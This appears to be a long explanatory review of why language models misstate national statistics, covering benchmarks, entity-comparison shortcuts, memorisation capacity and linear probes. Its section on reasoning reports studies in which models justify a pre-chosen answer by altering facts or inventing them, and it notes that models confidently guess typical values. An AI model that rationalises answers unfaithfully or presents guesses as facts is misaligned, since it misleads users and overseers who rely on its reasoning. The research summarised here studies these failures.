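AfroLlama-V1 may have lost knowledge when it was adapted. Jacaranda built the model to support new and expectant mothers, and trained it on Swahili, Xhosa, Zulu, Yorùbá, Hausa and English. In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested it on English multiple-choice exam questions with four options. It scored 36.4%, while an unadapted Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.4%. Llama 3.1 is a later version of the model that Jacaranda started from, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points. The training also did not include Igbo, which is consistent with AfroLlama-V1's score of zero in that language.

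Adaptation may have made N-ATLaS more robust to a change of language, contrary to the paper's conclusion. In Yorùbá it got 8% right, while Qwen3, Mistral Large 3 and Kimi K2.5 got between 2% and 5%. The paper hides this difference by comparing the two small models' average drop in accuracy with that of all six large models. The difference amounts to only a few questions, however.

N-ATLaS's fluency in a language was a poor guide to its accuracy on Nigerian statistics. Awarri Technologies trained the model on about the same number of examples in Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá. Human raters gave its Igbo 3.87 out of 5 overall and its Yorùbá 2.69, but it did slightly worse on the statistics in Igbo than in Yorùbá.

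### Why numbers are harder than narratives

The 54-country extension also has questions about culture, and Claude Opus 5 got 95.8% of them right, 70 points above its score on statistics. But the questions on culture and politics are less obscure, since they ask about things like capitals, leaders and landmarks, which many texts mention. Numerical answers are also scored more strictly. If the official fertility rate is 4.8, a model that answers 5.0 gets no more credit than one that answers 50, whereas on WorldBench's scale the answer of 5.0 would have an error of only 0.04. Official sources can also disagree, as the World Bank and national survey reports do on fertility rates for some countries. The researchers chose one source for each indicator, so a real figure from the other source could count as wrong.

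LocalBench, a test about US counties by Gao and colleagues, takes its narrative questions from local news and Reddit forums, so they are obscure too. It counts a number as correct if it is within 2% of the official value. Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on both types, with 52.5% on non-numerical questions and 12.8% on numerical ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 22.9% and 3.1%. The fame of the subjects therefore explains part of Claude Opus 5's 95.8%, but numbers remain much harder even when the narrative questions are about little-known places. The comparison is imperfect because another model graded the narrative answers and could accept a paraphrase.

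*NaijaFacts* suggests that the cause is how statistics are published. The Nigerian figures are public, but they sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models train mostly on prose, so the figures can be nearly absent from training data. This would explain why a model can name a country's leader but not give its maternal mortality rate. It also fits the LocalBench results, since few people write sentences about a county's cropland.

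The PDF format is probably not essential to these failures. The US Census Bureau publishes county figures in searchable databases, and models fail on those as well. British and American national statistics also come from official tables, yet the top models get most of them right. The *NanoKnow* results suggest that repetition in other texts may matter more than the format of the original. Newspapers reported Nigeria's new fertility rate, but they never report most cells in a survey. If repetition is the cause, models should do better on such headline figures than on the rest of the survey, but *NaijaFacts* does not compare the two.

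The researchers conclude that online prominence can't explain the Nigerian deficit, because the US has a much larger presence online than the UK, yet the models scored almost the same on both. But both countries have so much coverage that adding more may make little difference, so comparing them can't show what happens when coverage is thin. The way the researchers collected the answers may also widen the gap, since a search assistant is likely to find British and American figures that web pages display prominently, whereas most of the Nigerian answers came from one long survey report.

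*NaijaFacts* recommends retrieval from official tables as the remedy but does not test it. LocalBench offers modest support for this remedy. Web search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on numerical questions from 6.2% to 15.5%, although it made the model worse on narrative ones.

### Wrong answers and refusals

Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers in *NaijaFacts*, including its own, and no human graders checked its verdicts. Its instructions were to accept rounding, such as 89% for 88.9%, and to mark refusals and empty replies as incorrect. As with WorldBench, the scores therefore don't give hallucination rates.

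The number of refusals could change the hallucination rate substantially. N-ATLaS failed to answer 85 of the 100 English questions about Nigeria correctly. If all 85 responses were wrong answers, its hallucination rate was 100%. If 40 were refusals, the other 45 were wrong answers and the rate was 45 / 85, or 53%. The models were instructed to reply with only the answer, and the prompt did not mention declining, so refusals were probably uncommon.

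LocalBench allowed models to express uncertainty and recorded how often they answered. Qwen3-8B answered 75.2% of the numerical questions, nearly always wrongly, so its hallucination rate was about three-quarters. Qwen3-14B answered every question and got 4.0% right, for a hallucination rate of 96%. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, was no more accurate than several of the others, with an accuracy of 6.2%, but its hallucination rate was below 40% because it answered only 39.8% of the questions.

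## Which is larger: how small models choose between two entities

WorldBench and *NaijaFacts* asked models for figures, but users also ask models to compare two entities, such as whether Germans or the Dutch work longer weeks. A model can answer such a question without having retained either figure. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how models choose. In the smallest models tested, superficial cues, such as which name comes first in the question, predicted the choice better than the model's own figures did.

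### The questions

The study covers ten numerical attributes: the populations of 196 countries, the populations of 1,000 cities, building heights, mountain heights, river lengths, stadium capacities, university enrollments, people's social media follower counts, the atomic numbers of elements and the heat of chili peppers. None is a national average like weekly working hours.

For each attribute, the researchers sorted the entities by value and split them into a lower and an upper half. They paired each entity with one random partner from each half, which gave a mix of near ties and easy cases. They wrote 12 questions for each pair, using three wordings that asked for the larger entity and three that asked for the smaller, each with the names in both orders. For countries, this came to about 4,700 questions.

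Ten open models answered them. Seven are small: Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion), Qwen3 (1.7 and 8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The other three have 24 or 32 billion. The researchers also asked each model separately for every entity's figure, using three wordings, and kept the answer the model gave the highest probability.

### Three measures, worked through

Besides pairwise accuracy and internal consistency, Lehmann and colleagues measure numerical accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model's separate figures for the two items are in the right order.

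The table shows five pairs of invented countries, with populations in millions. The question is always which country has more people.

| Pair | Official figures | Model's separate figures | Larger by the model's figures | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10, 6 | 14, 5 | A | A |
| C, D | 30, 20 | 45, 25 | C | D |
| E, F | 8, 3 | 6, 4 | E | E |
| G, H | 50, 40 | 70, 35 | G | H |
| I, J | 12, 9 | 7, 11 | J | I |

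The model chooses correctly for A–B, E–F and I–J, so its pairwise accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. Its choice agrees with its own figures only for A–B and E–F, so its internal consistency is 40%. Its figures give the right order for every pair except I–J, so its numerical accuracy is 80%, which means it would choose correctly more often if it compared its own figures.

A model can score well on numerical accuracy without stating any country's population correctly. All ten of the model's figures in the table are wrong, some by 40% or more, yet it scores 80%. In the actual study, even the largest models' figures had substantial errors.

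### Better figures than choices

Numerical accuracy measures how often a model's separate figures for two entities put them in the right order, and pairwise accuracy measures how often the model chooses correctly when asked which is larger. Numerical accuracy was consistently well above pairwise accuracy. The smallest models chose barely better than chance, although their figures would often have given the right answer. Larger models chose better, but their numerical accuracy was not always higher. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models but lower pairwise accuracy than those same models.

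Part of the gap comes from the method. When a reply contained several numbers, the parser took the one closest to the truth. The study also used only the figure each model was most confident in, while pairwise accuracy averages over all 12 questions, including those that ask for the smaller entity, on which most models did worse.

An older experiment avoids this problem by using only figures that the model had right. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B for people's birth years, kept only the people whose years it got right, and then asked which of two people was born first. Comparing the years would have given a perfect score, but accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 75.6% across ten wordings of the question. For the latitudes of places, the best wording reached 56%. The stored figures had some influence on the choices, since answers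 often flipped when the researchers shifted the model's internal representation of a birth year. Lehmann and colleagues' results show that models from 2025 still make choices that don't match the figures they give.

### Separating order, fame and word association

If models don't reliably use their figures, something else must influence the choice. Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues: the order of the names, fame as measured by page views, and how closely a name is associated with words for "large". They measured this association with word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words from similar contexts close together. For countries, they checked whether a name lay closer to words such as "populous" and "powerful" or to words such as "tiny" and "remote". Botswana came out as "larger" than Yemen, although Yemen has more people.

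These cues are hard to separate from knowledge because they often point to the right answer. In 68% of the country pairs, the more populous country was also the more famous one, so a model that always named the more famous country would look fairly knowledgeable.

The researchers therefore built a balanced subset of the answers. They sorted the answers to each wording by four yes-or-no cues: whether the larger entity came first, was the more famous one, had a name closer to the "large" words, and was larger according to the model's own figures. This makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. They kept every answer in the rarest combination and drew the same number from each of the others. If the rarest has five answers, for example, the subset has 80. Within it, each cue favours the larger entity exactly half the time, regardless of the other cues.

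They measured the effect of each cue with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the larger entity / accuracy when it favours the smaller one

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. Some models prefer the first name and others the second, so when the cue was the order of the names, the researchers inverted any ratio below 1.

Order had the strongest effect of the three cues in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position it chose more often. Such a model can appear to guess at random even though its errors are highly predictable. For example, if it is right 70% of the time with one order and 35% with the other, its overall accuracy is 52.5%.

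The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association, and both effects appeared in models of all sizes. The ratio for the model's own figures reached about 1.5 in the largest models, but in most of the small and mid-sized ones it was lower than the ratio for order.

The effect of order is also the hardest to explain by an unmeasured factor. In Qwen3-1.7B, such a factor would need risk ratios of about 3.3 with both the order and the correctness of the answer. This is very unlikely, because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. Much weaker factors would be enough to explain the effects of fame and word association.

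The ratios can't be used to compare models, because the same 20-point increase in accuracy gives a ratio of 1.5 when it starts from 40% and 1.33 when it starts from 60%. There is also little evidence for countries alone. Because fame and population so often coincide, the balanced subset kept fewer than 100 of the roughly 4,700 country answers for eight of the ten models. The ranges above come from all ten attributes together.

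### Predicting a choice without the figures

The cues can also work together or against one another. To find out how much of a model's behaviour they explain jointly, Lehmann and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. One way to write it is:

P(model picks the first name) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·fame + c·association))

Here fame is +1 if the first entity is more famous and −1 if the second is, and association is coded the same way. The constant a represents a general preference for the first or second position. The researchers estimated the weights separately for each model, wording and attribute, and tested the predictions on answers they had not used for the estimates.

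Suppose a model has a = 0.8, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, and both cues favour Germany over the Netherlands. If the question names Germany first, the sum is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.3, and the probability of "Germany" is 79%. If it names the Netherlands first, the sum is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the probability of "the Netherlands" is 57%. The regression, which does not use the official working hours, therefore predicts that the model's answer will change when the order changes.

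The table shows how often the regression predicted the model's choice, whether or not that choice was correct.

| Model | Country populations | Average of all ten attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 62% | 59% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 81% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69% | 66% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral 24B | 69% | 64% |
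| OLMo 2 32B | 72% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 65% |

The more famous country is the larger one in 68% of pairs, so a model that was always right would choose the more famous country 68% of the time. A score near 70% for countries is therefore not in itself a sign of bias. OLMo 2 7B's score of 81% is harder to explain this way.

It is more informative to compare the regression with a rule that predicts each choice from the model's own figures. The regression predicted choices better than this rule for the smallest models and slightly worse for the larger ones, where it remained competitive. Neither method predicted the choices of the two 1-billion-parameter models well. Many of Llama 3 1B's answers fit neither its figures nor the cues and look like noise.

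A model's separate figures match its choices so poorly because the choices can depend on which name comes first. The figures give the same ranking in either order, so when the choice flips, they can agree with only one of the two answers. A model that flips on 40% of pairs therefore can't have an internal consistency above 80%, however good its figures are.

### What changes at 32 billion parameters

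When the figures and the cues pointed to different entities, the 1-billion-parameter models followed the cues more often, and the larger models followed their figures more often.

The larger models were also more likely to follow their figures when these were far apart. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two figures was on average about 0.79 standard deviations wider in answers that followed the figures than in answers that followed the cues. At 1 billion parameters, the difference was only 0.04. Figures that were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question were more common in answers that followed the cues, most clearly in the largest models.

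Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models select the better strategy for each question, which would explain why they choose better than smaller models whose figures are more accurate. But a model could produce the same pattern without selecting a strategy. If it adds up all the evidence at once, only a wide gap between the figures will outweigh the cues. The analysis is descriptive and can't distinguish these explanations.

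Working hours are a difficult case because Germany's average week is only 6% longer than the Dutch one. With a gap that small, even a 32-billion-parameter model may rely on the order of the names or on which country is more famous. Either cue could lead it to answer "Germany" to the question "Germany or the Netherlands?"

### How the cues arise in training

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed the same cues through training in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose developers publish the training text and intermediate versions, so the team could count how often each country had appeared by a given point in training. This is a more direct measure than page views.

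Models first tend to name the entity they have seen more often. In the OLMo 2 training text, France appears about three times as often as Brazil, though Brazil is about 15 times larger in area. Frequency is still a useful cue, because mentions and area have a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. Models then favour a position in the question, and some later choose by the actual values. On country area, the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters never moved beyond the position phase. The 13-billion version moved beyond it after about 1 trillion tokens of training text, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion.

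To test whether the training text causes these phases, Chan and colleagues trained models of 163 million parameters from scratch and varied the text. Models ended up choosing by position when worked comparisons made up none of the text or only 0.01% of it. They went through all three phases at 0.1% and skipped the position phase at 1%. Making all countries about equally frequent in the text weakened the first phase and helped the models learn the correct comparison sooner. However, selecting text to even out these frequencies also changes its subject matter, which may have affected the result.

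The OLMo 2 results come from models that had not yet been instruction-tuned, so they don't show that every tuned small model chooses by position. They do fit Lehmann and colleagues' finding that the cues predicted country choices better for the tuned OLMo 2 7B than for any other model.

Inconsistent comparisons also occur in newer models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined whether a model's choices between cities fit a single ranking by population. The choices of Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B did, but those of OLMo 3 7B, the only model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, looked like a mixture of nearly five rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes treated Denver as the third-largest US city and sometimes as the 41st (it is 19th). A single ranking can still be inaccurate. OLMo 3 7B had only one for the half-lives of radioactive substances,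 which the paper interprets as a sign that the model had learned little about the subject.

### Step-by-step reasoning

A model that immediately answers with a name has to retrieve two figures and compare them before it writes its first word. If it writes the figures down first, it can compare them by referring back to the text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's (2023) controlled experiments with invented biographies, reported in *Physics of Language Models*, models that had stored the facts perfectly compared them barely better than chance unless they wrote out the values first, even after 2.5 million practice questions. Lehmann and colleagues' newer results suggest that this limit is not absolute, since the 32-billion-parameter models often gave answers consistent with their figures without writing them down.

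To test the effect of reasoning, Lehmann and colleagues let the three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens before answering. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by nearly as much. The gap between small and large models narrowed. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, the effects of order, fame and word association became negligible. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, order mattered less but was still decisive, and the other two cues had about the same effect as before.

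Internal consistency did not approach 100%, even though the model could have stated both figures and compared them. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning texts to find out why. Some contained no real reasoning, some relied on rough arguments instead of figures, and some reached the token limit before giving an answer. In others, the figures differed from those the model had given when asked directly.

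A model may recall a different, more accurate figure when it reasons. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning can help a model retrieve even simple facts that it otherwise would not, partly because writing down related facts leads it to the right one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. Lehmann and colleagues measured consistency against figures given without reasoning, so a model could count as inconsistent if it recalled better figures while reasoning and based its choice on them.

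### Whether the figures bend to fit the choice

A reply such as "Germany, 40.5 hours against 36" gives the name before the figures. The model generates each token based on the earlier ones, and in ordinary text the number that follows the winner's name in such a comparison is nearly always the larger. The choice of name could therefore influence the figures, although a reader would assume that the model chose the name based on the figures.

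Lehmann and colleagues saw signs of this in many of the reasoning texts, where the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers that justified it. They did not count these cases, and their examples allow other explanations. When asked directly, Qwen3 32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier. When it reasoned about which was lower, it put Mount Davis at about 1,482 metres, wrote that Grand Colombier was probably higher, and then gave about 1,547 metres for it. The guess that Grand Colombier was higher may have influenced the second figure. But both new figures were closer to the official heights of 979 and 1,534 metres, so the model may have recalled the heights better when it reasoned.

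Older studies of large models found clearer cases outside national statistics. In *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024), a model wrongly answered whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9 when it had to answer first, but got it right when it reasoned first. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. Both nearly always began with yes or no. When that was wrong, they supported it with false statements, such as that 13 × 745 is 9,677. When asked about these statements separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

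The closest newer evidence is in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), which tested larger models on 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and the same question with the films swapped. Depending on the model, 0.04% to 13.5% of pairs met the paper's strict criteria for a contradiction, in which the model leaned towards the same answer, yes or no, both times. In a median of 52% of these pairs, the model changed the facts rather than its line of argument. For example, it gave the same film different release dates, so that the same answer seemed right both times. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models were justifying an answer they already favoured, but acknowledge that the changed wording may instead have led the models to recall different facts, which then produced the answer.

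There is evidence that changing a small model's answer can change the facts it states. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five models from 2024 with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On most of their yes-or-no tasks, they could predict the final answer well from a model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. They then altered this activity to make the opposite answer more likely. The model often invented a fact to support the new answer, for instance that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. None of the tasks involved statistics, and the researchers kept altering the activity while the model wrote, so they may have changed the facts and the answer separately. The same method had little success in changing the answers of a newer type of model trained specifically to reason.

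None of these studies directly tests whether a small model changes a national statistic to fit the country it has just named. A tester could check this by starting half of the replies with "Germany" and half with "The Netherlands", letting the model complete them, and comparing the German figures. If those figures averaged 39 hours after "Germany" and 35 after "The Netherlands", the name would have caused the difference, because the tester chose it, not the model.

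## Whether the figure is stored: capacity experiments and probes

When a small model gives 36 hours for the Netherlands, it may not have stored the correct figure, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it. Step-by-step reasoning or a better question might bring out a stored figure, but only more training or an outside source can supply a missing one.

### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. Storing one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so one of two options takes one bit. Allen-Zhu and Li used this measure in a 2024 paper from the same series as their experiments on comparing facts. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because the details were random, a model could not work them out and had to store them. A birth date was one of 67,200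 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits. Each person's details took 47.6 bits in total, not counting the name.

They trained models of 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on these biographies and calculated how many bits each model had stored, using the probabilities it gave to the correct details. Models could store about 2 bits per parameter when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it repeated each fact 100 times. The models could also use most of what they had stored. After further training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. This depended on varied wording, as models trained on only one wording of each biography could recite it but answered almost no questions about it.

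Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then calculated how many bits were still needed to encode the sequences with the trained model's help, and counted the reduction as stored. As they added sequences, the stored amount rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters.

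Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the names and personal details, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token. Allen-Zhu and Li's lower estimate is probably the better guide for statistics, which also appear within sentences that a model needs parameters for. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

Compression can lower the limit. People often compress a model to 4 bits per parameter so that it fits on a laptop. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with one common method, capacity fell from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. Compressing to 8 bits made almost no difference.

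### Whether the world's statistics would fit

These estimates make it possible to check whether a small model has room for official statistics:

bits needed = countries × indicators × years × bits per figure

A figure with three digits, such as 33.9, is one of 1,000 possibilities, so it takes about 10 bits to store. A collection of 1,000 indicators for 200 countries over 50 years would take 1,000 × 200 × 50 × 10 = 100 million bits. This estimate is high, because a country's figures change little from year to year, and recording a small change takes fewer bits than recording a new number.

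The table compares these 100 million bits with the capacity of a model with 1 billion parameters.

| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Total capacity (bits) | Share the statistics would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 3.6 billion | 2.8% |
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 billion | 5% |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 1 billion | 10% |
| Seen 1,000 times, then compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.7 billion | 14% |
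| Seen 100 times among mostly useless text | 0.05 | 50 million | 200% |

The whole collection fits easily within the capacities in the first four rows. Average weekly hours alone, for 200 countries and 50 years, would take 100,000 bits, or 0.005% of the capacity in the second row. So a lack of room for these figures can't explain why a small model gets them wrong.

The last row comes from an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each of which appeared too rarely for the models to learn it. The models still saw every useful fact 100 times, but their capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they saw each useful fact 1,000 times, their capacity was lower by a factor of only 1.3 than with 100 repetitions and no useless text.

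The table also assumes that all of a model's capacity is available for statistics, but the model has to store grammar, several languages and other content from the training text as well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. A small model can store only a small part of its training text.

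### Why rare figures lose out

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this competition by mixing invented biographies into real web text. In one test, a model with 70 million parameters read 320,000 biographies, which made up a fifth of its training text. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, the biographies contain fewer than 20 million bits, and a model of this size could hold about 140 million. Yet the model's accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero, even after it had seen each one about 3,000 times. When they made up more than 30% of the text, accuracy began to rise steadily.

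This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which 1,000 repetitions were enough even though only an eighth of the text was useful. The results probably differ because of the rest of the text. A model gains little from random biographies that it sees at most once, so they compete little with the useful text, whereas real web text has patterns that a model can keep learning for a long time.

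Gu and colleagues explain the result as a knapsack problem, in which someone with limited space packs the items that are worth most for their size. Training reduces a model's prediction errors. Using one more bit of capacity for a fact reduces them in proportion to how often the fact comes up. Using it for general text reduces them too, but by less and less as the model improves. In a small model, general text is still worth more than a rare fact, so an ideal learner would store none of the rare facts. In a larger model the order reverses, and it would store nearly all of them. The frequency a fact needs therefore depends on the model's capacity M:

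threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly errors on general text fall as models grow. In the experiments, the whole exponent was about 1.15, so a fact must appear about 14 times as often for a model with a tenth of the capacity to learn it. If 1,000 appearances are just enough for a model with 10 billion parameters to learn a figure, a model with 1 billion would need about 14,000 in the same amount of text.

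Another experiment shows even more clearly that lack of capacity was not the problem. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues deleted half of the biographies at random but held their total share of the text constant, each remaining one appeared more often, and accuracy rose to 37%. When they retained 62.5% of the biographies instead, accuracy was near zero. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Cram Less to Fit More*. Once the facts in the training text exceed a model's capacity, the model gets fewer right than it has the capacity to store. The shortfall grows when some facts are much more frequent than others, and removing some of the facts from the text helps.

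In real models, it is harder to separate size from frequency. Smith and colleagues, whose test of scholarly references covered models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, found that a model's size explained 42% of the variation in quality and the number of publications on a topic another 18%. In their fitted formula, the quality score rises with

1.48 × log₁₀(parameters) + 0.46 × log₁₀(publications on the topic)

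so a tenfold larger model gains as much as it would from a topic with about 1,600 times as many publications. This probably understates the value of repetition, because a new publication mostly adds new facts and doesn't repeat old ones. Citations are a more direct measure of how often a particular work comes up. The real works that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. Larger models reached rarer facts, as the threshold would predict.

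A 1-billion-parameter model has enough capacity to store the world's working-hours statistics, but it has so much else to learn that it stores a figure only if that figure is very common in its training data. Official statistics are also harder to learn than the birth dates of imaginary people, because each person has one birth date, which every biography repeats. The Netherlands has a new average for working hours every year, as well as separate averages for men, women and full-time workers, and the sentences that report them are nearly identical. Each figure gets only some of the repetitions, and the rest train the model towards different digits.

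### What a linear probe can read from a model

The experiments with biographies show what models can store under controlled conditions. *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England study by Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), is the most relevant one for real statistics. It compared what models write about a place with the information in their internal activity.

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations or hidden states. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns such a list into an estimate:

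estimate = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

Here h₁ to h₄₀₉₆ are the activations. The researchers choose the constant b and the weights w so that the estimates come close to known official figures, and they leave the language model unchanged.

The study covered 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 US companies, with seven to 13 variables for each group. None of the variables was weekly working hours. The researchers gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and either let it write the number or applied the probe to the activations of the last token. They fitted each regional probe on some areas and tested it on others, without splitting any US state, EU country or similar unit between the two sets, so a probe tested on Texas counties was fitted only on counties in other states.

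They scored both methods with the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the estimates with the order of the official values. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Statistic | Written answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| US counties: population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| US counties: unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| US counties: personal income per person | 0.61 | 0.73 |
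| US counties: mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| US counties: businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| German districts: unemployment rate | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| German districts: government employees per 1,000 people | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| EU regions: unemployment rate | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| EU regions: burglaries per 100,000 people | −0.43 | 0.62 |

The model's written answers were about as good as the probe's estimates for common statistics but much worse for unusual ones. For burglaries, the model tended to put the regions in the wrong order, though its activations contained enough information to rank them fairly well.

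Buckmann and colleagues repeated the test on US counties and companies with four models from 2024: Llama 3.2 1B, Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. The probe outperformed the written answers by an average of 0.16 for the two largest models and by more for the two smaller ones. The probe's accuracy rose consistently with model size, while the accuracy of the written answers rose less regularly.

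QwQ-32B, a newer model from 2025 that was trained to reason, generated a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with eight for the model it was based on. Its figures were better on the three county statistics where the base model was worst, but not consistently better overall. A probe on the base model still beat both models' answers on most variables.

### Why written answers bunch on typical values

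Llama 3 8B gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For the other county statistics that Buckmann and colleagues plotted, it gave only a few different numbers, and many counties with different official figures received the same answer. Within most states it gave several values, so it wasn't simply repeating one value per state.

The way a model writes numbers can explain this. If it hasn't stored a county's unemployment rate, the most probable digits are those that usually appear in such sentences. Suppose that in text about similar counties, the rate is 3.9% in 12% of cases and every other value is less common. The most probable answer is then 3.9% for all of them. This is wrong for 88% of the counties, but it looks reasonable because most of their rates are within a point or two of it. When tests reward guessing over "I don't know", developers have little reason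 to train models not to guess.

The same process would produce believable errors about working hours. Forty hours is the standard full-time week in many countries and appears often in text about work. A model that hasn't stored national averages could easily write 40, or a number close to it, for many countries. An answer of 40 would be too high for every EU country in 2025, yet few readers would question it. Repeating the question wouldn't expose the error, but asking about many countries would, because the model would give nearly the same number for countries whose official averages differ.

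QwQ-32B's reasoning text shows a more elaborate version of this. When asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, the model first suggested a national rate of 3 to 4%, later settled on about 1.8%, and then considered whether the county's economic problems might make the county's rate slightly higher. A reader who saw only the final percentage could not tell that it was an adjusted national average.

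Bunching also makes the 16-point gap harder to interpret. Counties with the same written answer are tied, so the answers don't rank them, while a probe gives nearly every county a slightly different value. Part of the probe's lead may come from this finer scale. The researchers also dropped written answers outside the expected range, such as unemployment above 50%, which makes the remaining answers look better than those a user would see.

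### Whether the probe finds a stored figure or an estimate

The Bank of England study's results don't show that the models had stored the official figures and failed to write them, although its subtitle, "LLMs know more than they say", could suggest this. A probe learns from true values, and it may have learned to estimate a statistic from other information in the activations. If the activations indicate that a county is poor, rural and in the South, a probe can learn from other counties that such places tend to have more overdue mortgages. It would then rank counties fairly well even if the model had never encountered a mortgage figure.

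Several results support this explanation. The probes' estimates were spread out like the real values but did not reproduce them exactly. For most variables, 50 examples were enough to fit a probe that beat the written answers, which is easier to explain if the activations already contain broad information about places. Probes fitted on US states also gave good estimates for counties on most variables. Buckmann and colleagues describe the information as generalised knowledge about regions and suggest using it to estimate figures missing from datasets.

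The results for county populations also suggest that a linear probe is better at detecting broad differences between places than at recovering an exact number, even one the model has stored. The model often wrote these populations exactly, so it must have stored many of them, yet the probe did slightly worse than the written answers.

Still, the probe does more than sort places by region. Within most of the large states the researchers checked, it also ranked counties better than the written answers did, except by population. It can also work without official figures for the statistic in question. In one experiment, the researchers fitted a small neural network on official figures for other variables and on the model's own written answers for the target. The network's estimates beat those written answers by 7.2 points on average. Although individual answers were often wrong, together they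 contained a pattern the network could use. Neither result rules out that the estimates relied mostly on local wealth or population density.

To separate storage from estimation, researchers could predict each figure from a place's location, income and population, then test whether the model's activations predict the error in that prediction. If a model had stored the Dutch average of 31.9 hours, its activations should help distinguish that figure from the value expected for a rich country with many part-time workers. Buckmann and colleagues did not run this test.

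*Inside-Out* (2025) offers better evidence that models can store specific facts that don't appear in their answers. It scored answers to factual questions once from a model's internal activity and once from its outputs. The internal scores revealed more knowledge for all three models on all four types of fact. The average difference was 57% for a Gemma model but only 14% for a Llama model, so hidden knowledge seems to vary a good deal between models.

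### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

Researchers can also test for stored facts without examining activations. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by researchers at Google and the Technion, did this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. The researchers first gave a model the original article up to the point where the answer appears and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers on either task were correct. They then asked four questions without the article, two that followed the order of the original sentence and two that reversed it. They counted the fact as known only if the model answered each question correctly more than half the time.

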